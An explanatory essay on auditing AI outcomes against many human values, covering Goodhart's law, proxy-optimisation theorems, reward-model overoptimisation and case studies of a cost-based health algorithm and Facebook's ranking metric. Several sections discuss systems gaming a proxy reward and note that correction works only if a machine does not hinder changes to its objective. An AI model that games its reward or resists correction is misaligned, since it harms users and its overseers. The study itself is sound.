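# Auditing AI outcomes against many human values

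## What it means to audit outcomes against many values

Auditing an AI system's outcomes against many values means checking how the system affects people on each of a list of things that matter to them, such as health, fairness, learning and autonomy, and documenting the results so that others can examine them. Like any audit of an AI system, it uses written criteria. Most checks use only one or a few criteria, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly or the number of people who keep using a product, but the people who live with these systems care about much more.

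A hypothetical tutoring chatbot shows why someone might want to audit outcomes against many values. The company that sells it to secondary schools judges it only by the share of pupils who return within a week. This measure is reasonable in that a pupil who never opens the tutor learns nothing from it and one who returns has probably found some use in it, but she may return because the tutor does her homework. The return rate doesn't measure whether she can solve a quadratic equation in an exam, or whether she is willing to struggle with a hard problem for ten minutes before asking for help. She may well return sooner if the tutor calls her weak essay excellent than if it points out where the argument fails. The rate also rises if she talks to the tutor at two in the morning because that is easier than talking to her classmates.

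### The basic terms

The return rate leaves out at least learning, independence, honesty and wellbeing. Each of these is a value dimension, a distinct thing people care about in an outcome, which an auditor scores separately. The return rate is a metric, a number computed from data to stand for a value or a goal. It is also a proxy, because the company uses it in place of what it really wants.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that every metric is a proxy for something else. One of their examples shows how far a metric can be from what it stands for, even before anyone tries to exploit the difference. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for entries in patients' medical records that predict a later stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no medical sense.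 The records showed strokes only as billing codes, which a patient gets only by seeing a doctor and having the right tests, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a system or its builders push a metric upward. A head teacher who glances at the return rate once a term applies almost none. A company that tries two versions of the tutor every week and keeps the one with more returning pupils applies a fair amount, and a company that trains the model with return visits as its reward applies more. Thomas and Uminsky point out that training a deep learning model means adjusting its parameters to improve a measure, so the measure is a target from the start.

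The return rate may not reflect what pupils value, even if they come back by choice. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates several things an AI system could serve: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her choices reveal, the preferences she would have under better conditions, her interests, and values. Return visits are evidence about revealed preferences at most. If a pupil chooses to get the answers tonight and then fails the exam in June, the system has served her revealed preferences but not her interests.

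### Behaviour, outcomes and procedures

In an outcome audit, someone other than the team that built a system checks, against stated criteria, how its use affects people, and documents the check. Much of what is called AI auditing examines something else, and the tutor example can illustrate the differences.

An assessor could test the tutor's behaviour by asking it five hundred sample questions and grading the replies for accuracy and candour. A researcher could assess outcomes by following the pupils for a year and comparing their unaided work with that of similar pupils who had no tutor. A third assessor could check the company's procedures, such as whether it carried out a risk assessment, keeps a log of complaints and has someone who signs off each update, without testing the tutor or meeting a pupil. A good result on one of the three is weak evidence for the others. Even if the tutor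 answered all five hundred questions honestly and accurately and the company had all these procedures in place, the tutor could still leave pupils unable to work alone.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that test behaviour provides little evidence about outcomes, because a deployed model is part of a larger pipeline of data, software and human decisions, and users change their habits in response to its output and find uses for it that no tester foresaw. Developers can also engineer a test result, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues more formally that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution of cases, so a high score is evidence about that distribution and cannot show how the model will perform once the cases change.

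Vadlamani and colleagues sort audits of deployed systems into six categories, taken from a report by NIST, the US standards institute. Two of them come close to auditing outcomes in the sense used here. Human-AI interaction audits examine how users understand, trust and act on what a system tells them, and large-scale impact audits cover harms across populations and institutions. Functional audits and safety and security audits mostly concern behaviour, though in real use rather than in a laboratory. Compliance audits check a system against laws and company policies, which often means checking procedures, and operational audits cover infrastructure such as data collection and logging. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that human-AI interaction, where a tutor's effect on independence would show, has no good benchmarks and that it is unclear where to start. They also use "audit" more loosely,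 to include checks by a company's own staff.

The drift from outcomes to procedures predates AI. In *'Improving ratings'*, a commentary on the spread of audit through British universities, the anthropologist Strathern (1997) observed that the audits had less to do with students' education than with the institution's provision for it. Procedures leave documents, which are easier to inspect than what a student has learned.

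The words "stated criteria" in the definition also matter, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. COMPAS estimates the risk that a defendant in the US criminal justice system will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same risk for each group. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude from the dispute that, without a clear specification, two analyses of the same data can reach opposite verdicts.

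### Complexity and fragility of value

According to the complexity of value thesis, what humans value cannot be summed up in one simple principle or quantity. If this is right, looking for a better single number will not solve the tutor's troubles. The thesis's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who illustrated it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump.

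The Outcome Pump makes whatever outcome its user specifies more probable, by any physically possible route. Suppose the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He can't give the device instructions in English, so he sets it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the sky, which scores very well on that measure. He could add a rule against explosions, but she might then leave the building by falling from a second-storey window and breaking her neck. Each added rule excludes only one bad route. He wanted her alive, but also unhurt, not terrified, and not on a desert island away from everyone she knows. He would accept some losses to save her, perhaps the family dog, but not others. A human rescuer wouldn't need any of this spelled out, because most of the terrible plans would never occur to them.

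The essay is about how much information a goal must contain before pursuing it gives good results. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky warned against the common misreading that it claims a machine could never understand or predict human values. The distinction matters for current systems because a chatbot can write a sound essay on the importance of independent thought while its maker trains it to keep users coming back.

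His reference entry *complexity of value* states the thesis more precisely, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. According to the entry, no short program captures what people want. To make this intuitive, the entry reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

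Two values that increase together when a system optimises weakly for one of them can diverge when it optimises strongly. This is Yudkowsky's reply to the objection that the items reduce to one another, for example that people want freedom because it makes them happy. A system that can raise happiness only a little may well do it by giving people a little more freedom. A much more powerful system will search for whatever raises happiness most, which is unlikely to be freedom. Similarly, while the company gives the return rate little attention, the easiest way for the tutor to raise it may be to teach well.

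*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues against reducing all value to happiness, the most tempting candidate for a master value. The futurist Greg Stock had told Yudkowsky that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and do it better than the real thing. Yudkowsky answered that he would not take them, because he values making the discovery as well as the feeling. He argues that all value reduces to happiness only if happiness is the only consequence of our actions that counts, not just the most important one. This won't persuade someone who would happily take the pill. But a school has reason to agree with him, because a pupil can feel that she understands algebra when she doesn't, and a satisfaction survey records only the feeling.

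Fragility of value is the further, stronger claim that losing even a small part of what we value could ruin the result. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing repeatedly. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever. The Alignment Forum's entry on complexity of value compares this to dialling nine of ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

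The stronger claim deserves more caution because Yudkowsky asserts more in the essay than he demonstrates. He says that only some losses would be fatal, and that the full defence rests on about three-quarters of his earlier posts. His cases also assume an agent that controls the whole future and pushes its goal to the limit. A school tutor is nothing like that; if its lessons grow repetitive, pupils complain and the company changes them. An audit needs only the weaker premise that a failure on one dimension can do more harm than its share of the list suggests. For example, a tutor that teaches false chemistry is not a good tutor, even if it meets every other standard.

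A reader commenting under the reference entry questions whether the degree of complexity matters, since nobody is in a position to write down a final goal and commit to it. Someone replies in the same thread that the difficulty may extend even to modest requests, such as having a machine paint all the cars pink without doing anything else drastic. If so, making a product narrow is not enough to avoid the problem.

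### Goodhart's law

A short metric leaves things out because human values are complex. It also tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation. According to Thomas and Uminsky, the banks targeted monetary quantities that had a stable relationship to inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. It had depended on other people's behaviour, which changed in response to the targets. McIntyre (2000) gives the standard reason, that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of assets.

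The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern's paper on university audits, which follows an argument by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more universities and students expect this grade, the less it distinguishes one student from another. The sentence is therefore a criticism of auditing, and it applies to any auditor who publishes a fixed list of scores and collects them every year.

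The same thing happens to AI benchmarks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* describes how developers train on public data that includes the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' tastes, so that the score increasingly measures that effort. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the metric further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between metric and goal occur.

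### One number or a long list

Single numbers are still useful. The tutoring company already has the return rate in its server logs, so collecting it costs almost nothing. A school can use it to compare two tutors, and can write it into a contract with a penalty attached. A long list of values leaves less out, but it lacks many of these advantages.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a slate of metrics and advise against combining them into a single score, partly because several measures are harder to game at once than one. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and contribution to the community. Some of these are harder to assess than hours recorded on a timesheet. Somebody has to judge integrity, for example, and two partners may judge it differently. The firm must also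 still turn the seven assessments into one figure, with or without a published formula, because a bonus is a single sum of money.

On a fixed budget, auditing more values also makes the estimate for each one less precise. Suppose the tutor's auditor can afford 1,000 pupil assessments, each covering one value. If she uses them all on independence, she can estimate the share of pupils who work unaided to within about 3 percentage points. If she spreads them over ten values, with 100 for each, the margin grows to about 10 points. A five-point shortfall against the school's standard would be clear with the smaller margin but could easily be due to chance with the larger one. Even with precise results, the school still has to decide what to do about the contract if the tutor raises test marks but lowers independence.

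A longer list is never complete either. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can predict which of their values they will need to judge an outcome. Chris Wiggins, a data scientist whom Thomas and Uminsky quote, similarly argues from product work that we cannot know in advance everything users will experience, so we cannot know which metrics would capture it. He recommends asking the users. For the tutor, that means interviewing pupils and teachers as well as collecting scores. Interviews also cost money, and their results are even harder to compare.

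### The steps of an audit

An audit of the tutor would have six steps, each involving the trade-off between a short list and a long one.

1. Choose the values. Someone has to decide that independence belongs on the list and, say, the school's league-table position does not. Parents, pupils and the company will not agree, so the choice needs a procedure as well as a result.
2. Measure them. Honesty might come from graded transcripts and learning from a test that pupils sit without the tutor. Wellbeing is harder, and may need both a questionnaire and a comparison group.
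3. Combine the scores, or keep them apart. An average lets good marks for learning hide poor marks for honesty. A separate minimum for each value prevents that, at the risk that almost every tutor fails something.
4. Sample. No auditor can check every value for every pupil in every conversation, so she decides how many to cover and how to pick them.
5. Report. The school needs to know how uncertain each finding is, and the auditor has to settle what the public may see and what any applicable law or standard requires.
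6. Act. The findings have to reach a body that can use them, whether that is the school that can end the contract, the company that can retrain the tutor, or a regulator with power over both.

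## How optimising one measure damages the values it omits

Optimising a metric can harm a value it omits when the two draw on the same limited resource, such as a pupil's evening, because the easiest way to get more of one may then be to take from the other. The omitted value does not necessarily suffer. If the tutoring company raised its return rate and pupils' independence stayed the same, the school would lose nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such trade-offs end badly.

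### The model and its theorem

Their model describes the world with L numerical attributes, each representing one thing a person cares about. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. A constraint function, C, also rises with every attribute. Only states where C is zero or less are possible, so past some point, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

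The person cannot write down all L attributes she cares about, so she gives the machine a proxy that covers only J of them. This is an omitted-value proxy, called a "subset proxy" in the literature. The machine then moves through possible states, by any route, until the proxy reaches or approaches its highest attainable value. If the proxy has no upper limit, it keeps rising without end.

If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that whether this is bad depends on how low the minimums are and how much the omitted attributes matter.

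Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad. With U and C continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, these two statements are equivalent:

1. For every real number u, the set of states s with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
2. For every real number u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that, if the floor of k lies below B, optimising the proxy is u-costly.

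"u-costly" means that as the proxy converges to its highest attainable value, true utility ends up no higher than u. If the proxy repeatedly approaches that value without settling there, true utility keeps returning to about u or lower. Since u can be any number, the person can end up arbitrarily worse off.

The set of possible states worth at least u is compact if it is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worth less than u. The first statement implies the second because a compact set contains a state where the proxy is highest. From that state, the machine can lower the omitted attribute k, if its floor allows, and use what this frees to raise the proxy further. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so the machine must end up in a state worth less than u.

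Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more easily recognised sufficient condition, which is essentially diminishing returns. It holds when utility and cost are each a sum over attributes, each extra unit of an attribute adds at least some fixed amount to the cost, and, as an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of cost never rises and tends towards zero.

One example of the model is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Optimising a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality first raises true utility and then lowers it, as does optimising any other pair. The damage is milder than in the theorem because the constraint uses squares, so pushing an attribute below zero frees no room for the others.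 The optimiser therefore stops at a true utility of about 14.1, compared with 20 when all four attributes are equal.

### A budget of ten hours

A smaller example shows the full effect. Suppose a pupil has ten hours a week for homework and spends *a* hours with the tutor and *b* hours working alone. Her true utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The company uses *a* alone as its proxy for her utility.

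| Hours with the tutor (a, the proxy) | Hours alone (b) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The pupil benefits from the first four hours the company wins, so a trial that stopped there would look like a success. The next four hours undo that benefit. The last step in the table raises the proxy by less than 1% but lowers her utility by 2.3 units, and each further tenfold cut in b lowers it by about 2.3 more, without limit. The example satisfies the theorem's conditions if the attributes are ln a and ln b rather than the hours themselves, because hours can't fall below zero but ln b has no lower bound.

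In the example, the pupil becomes infinitely worse off because the utility function has no lower limit and the optimiser never stops. Either assumption can be false, and no real pupil becomes infinitely worse off because her time alone falls from six minutes a week to thirty-six seconds.

### When optimisation is limited

The theorem describes where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there. A company that tries two versions of its tutor a week may change the product or the metric before it gets near the proxy's maximum. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the claim that every misspecified goal has some dangerous amount of optimisation from the claim that some single amount is dangerous for every misspecified goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is of the first kind, so a school cannot use it to work out whether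 its tutor has already been optimised past the peak.

The outcome also depends on whether the omitted value has a floor. If the school timetables one hour of unaided work a week, b cannot fall below 1, and the optimiser stops at (9, 1), with a utility of 2.20. A pupil who began at (5, 5) is worse off, but one who began with only two hours of each, a utility of 1.39, is better off. She was using only four of the ten hours, so her time with the tutor could grow without reducing her time alone until all ten were full.

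This is close to the first objection in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), where the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is in one way too weak. The condition shows that optimising the proxy would be harmful if the floors were low enough, but not that it is harmful with the floors we have. In Neth's example, optimisation raises the value of the state from 4 to about 4.25, even though compactness holds.

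Neth's second objection is that the condition is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. With such a function, every state has a utility of at least u when u is low enough, so the set in the theorem is no longer bounded. But an unlimited utility function can be compressed into the range between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. The optimiser then does what it did before and still leaves the person in a worse state than she could have had, but the theorem no longer applies.

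Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Since an optimiser that settles drives omitted attributes to their floors, Actual Balance implies that the final state is worse than the starting one. The condition holds for the pupil who began at (5, 5) and fails for the one who began with two hours of each. It requires only judgements about which states are better, which is much less than a utility function.

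This seems to me the more useful condition for an audit. An auditor can apply Neth's version by asking a school whether it would accept pupils who cannot work alone at all in return for the best possible result on everything the company measures. If it would not, the metric needs watching. Neth also argues that avoiding a proxy is worth giving up at most the difference between the best attainable utility and the utility at the proxy's optimum. With the timetabled hour, that is 3.22 minus 2.20, or about 1.02.

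Neth concedes that these results also concern only the long run, and that a proxy can be wrong in ways other than omitting values.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite, distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can fail.

- Regressional: the score contains some error, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest. A developer who tests 200 versions of a model on one benchmark and releases the winner should expect it to do less well on a fresh test.
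- Extremal: the metric tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. A model trained on people's preferences may learn that longer answers tend to win, and then, under enough pressure, write answers far longer than anyone wants.
- Causal: the metric and the goal occur together, but raising the metric does not bring about the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a valuable one, which it can reach only rarely. If the designer gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the final reward, the agent's best policy can be to stay there for good, which is the worst possible result for the person.
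- Adversarial: someone with different aims learns how the metric works and manipulates it. Loan applicants who find out which entries a credit-scoring model rewards can change those entries without becoming any more likely to repay.

These mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that their effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so designers have to validate a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face in use.

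### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the dependence on the measure precise with a simpler model, M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G is the goal and ξ is an error. In most of their results, the error is independent of the goal. Someone scores many candidates, such as possible versions of the tutor, and keeps only the top few by M. The effect on G depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

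Normally distributed errors have thin tails and do little harm. If the goal G is also normally distributed, stricter selection on the measure M keeps raising the expected value of G, although the correlation between the two among the selected candidates falls very slowly to zero. Errors with a power-law distribution have heavy tails, so huge errors are uncommon but never negligible. If G is bounded, its expected value then first rises and later falls sharply as selection gets stricter.

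Nearly every candidate with an extremely high score has that score because of a huge error. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score, and when errors follow a power law, those that exceed a higher threshold also tend to exceed it by more. The very highest scores therefore go disproportionately to poor candidates.

For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, keeping fewer than about half the candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and few metrics of anything people care about come close to that.

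In the bounded case with independent errors, extreme selection is "harmful" only in the sense that it wastes effort, because the expected value of the goal returns to what a random choice would have given. If the goal has heavier tails than the error, selecting on the metric works very well. Harm can be unlimited only if the errors depend on the goal, for example if their tails are heaviest at the worst outcomes.

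In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the result is the same as under independence. The goal keeps rising while its correlation with the metric disappears, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign case. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, it does so faster when the tail is lighter. This is only one constructed case, but it shows that an auditor needs to know where the large errors fall, as well as how heavy the tail is, to predict the damage.

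It is still unknown how common heavy-tailed errors are in deployed systems, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list the question for future work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a system and its users produces these errors. In their simulation of a recommender, the developer's metric underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape a user's preferences. Although the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the algorithm with the best metric scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539. They do not offer this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it gives auditors a good reason to examine the cases where metric and outcome disagree most, as well as the overall correlation.

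### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then train a chatbot to score well on it. Checking true preferences at every stage would have taken an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models on those labels.

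They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold model scored the results.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. For reinforcement learning, the curve is R(d) = d(α − β log d), where α and β depend on factors such as the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. The gold score rises, peaks and then declines. According to the formula, the whole gain is lost when d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

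The models are now several generations old, and the experiment doesn't directly test what happens when a measure omits values. The gold standard was a single number and the proxies were flawed estimates of it, so the experiment is closer to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model than to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's.

The shape of the curve has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The location of the peak is harder to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but identified no explicit law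 for its effect, so a developer cannot use their curves to predict how much more optimisation a given amount of extra feedback would allow.

Recent theory has focused on very strong optimisers. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can agree with human values almost everywhere and still be disastrous. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. It values three of them exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The paper proves that, in worlds that vary continuously, such proxies exist however strict the test of agreement, as long as it allows any disagreement. It also has a related result for trade-off proxies, which include every value but weigh them wrongly. The paper notes that it shows only that these proxies exist, not that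 training is likely to produce one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go further in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, giving conditions under which almost any fixed objective that rewards outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent of suitably limited capability produces valuable results. Cross and colleagues also favour limiting optimisation, for instance with a quantilizer, which chooses from among the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best.

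### Revising the proxy at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a different remedy, which is to let the proxy change. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because in the worst case the machine ruins an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise something in the proxy.

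The person also needs to know the sensitivity of each attribute, which is roughly how much utility it adds per unit of resource in the current state. In the ten-hour example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. At (1, 9), an extra hour with the tutor is worth nine times as much as an extra hour alone, so the company's proxy is the right one. At (5, 5) the two are worth the same, and at (9, 1) an extra hour alone is worth nine times as much.

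If the proxy consists of the J most sensitive attributes, any efficient improvement in it is also a true improvement, as long as the world stays close enough to its starting state. The person has to return before the machine moves the world out of that neighbourhood, and choose the most sensitive attributes again each time. The guarantee therefore depends on the machine's speed multiplied by the time between visits. Suppose that each month the company's changes move one more hour of the pupil's week from b to a, beginning at (1, 9). After four months the pupil is at her best point, and if the company checks then, it can stop or change its target. After eight months she is back where she started, and by the end of the ninth she has no time alone, so an annual check comes too late. If the company works twice as fast, the first check is due after two months.

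This amounts to a formal case for repeated audits. Approving the tutor only once, before launch, leaves the proxy fixed, as in the theorem. The periodic look at the state of the world is an outcome audit, and it has to cover the values the proxy omits, because their sensitivity rises unnoticed. The interval between audits should therefore depend on how fast the system is changing people's lives, not on the financial year.

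Neth doubts that anyone can carry out the remedy as written. It requires us to measure every attribute, at least in principle, and to measure sensitivities, which means measuring true utility. People use proxies because they cannot do these things. Occasional checks partly answer this objection. The company could afford to interview a hundred pupils twice a year, even though it could never feed such interviews into its weekly decisions, so it could still check a value that is too expensive to optimise. This does not help with values that nobody knows how to measure.

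For those, Neth suggests a weaker procedure called "chill optimization", which assumes only that we can tell whether things are getting better or worse overall. We optimise the best proxy we have, stop if things get worse, and look for a better proxy before trying again. This may not reach the best outcome, and the first attempt may do harm before anyone stops it. Someone must also be able to stop it. Neth warns that people may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a proxy that is visibly failing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee likewise holds only if the machine does not hinder people from changing its objective.

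## Cases in which one metric displaced other values

Three well-documented cases involve an algorithm that picked patients for extra medical care, the ranking of posts on Facebook, and an update to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In each case, the people in charge had sensible reasons for the measure they chose, but it worked against something else that they or their users wanted.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

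Many US health systems run programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to help decide who gets them. Such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools.

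The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next. The hospital used predicted cost as a proxy for need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th. Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record spending carefully, and the programme existed partly to save money. But it left out any illness that did not lead to spending.

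Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had one algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective. They linked these to the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

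An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap in costs, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination, and mistrust of doctors.

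In the study's best-known result, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. Ragnedda and Ruiu present this increase as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the effect was smaller when Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on other measures. The table describes the patients whom each new algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

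| What the algorithm predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. But that group then accounted for a smaller part of total spending, which matters to a programme that has to save money.

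The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, they planned to add similar improvements to a future version of the product.

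A wider audit would have needed to count illnesses at each score, separately for Black and White patients. The hospital already had the records, and the audit could have used a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses 1,024 patients from this dataset, 3% of the total, to test a method for finding biased labels, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased of the three measures in the table.

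Giving the algorithm more data about each patient would not necessarily have helped. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show why with an example from policing. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. He has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses his address to predict arrests will still rate him the greater risk, since he is more likely to be arrested again. Including the address therefore improves the model's predictions of arrest, the proxy, but worsens its predictions of offending, which is what the court wants to know about.

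A count of chronic conditions, like the billing codes for strokes, misses illness that no doctor has diagnosed. The programme is meant to help patients, and the algorithm's users assumed that the sickest would benefit most. To check that assumption, an auditor would have to compare patients who joined the programme with similar patients who did not.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

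In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would change how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* as more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive consumption was worse for people's wellbeing, and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. Fortune (2018) reported that month that changes to the feed had already cut time on Facebook by roughly 5%, so the company was not simply maximising screen time.

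But it also had another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and that staff feared users would eventually leave. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was meant to reverse the decline. It gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or message. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of a group or strangers.

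According to KEYT, a US television station, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and the company used the answers to adjust the weights for different relationships.

But all the points were for actions, which don't show whether a conversation was friendly or a post was true. In 2018 a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments together would have been worth 480,000 points before multipliers.

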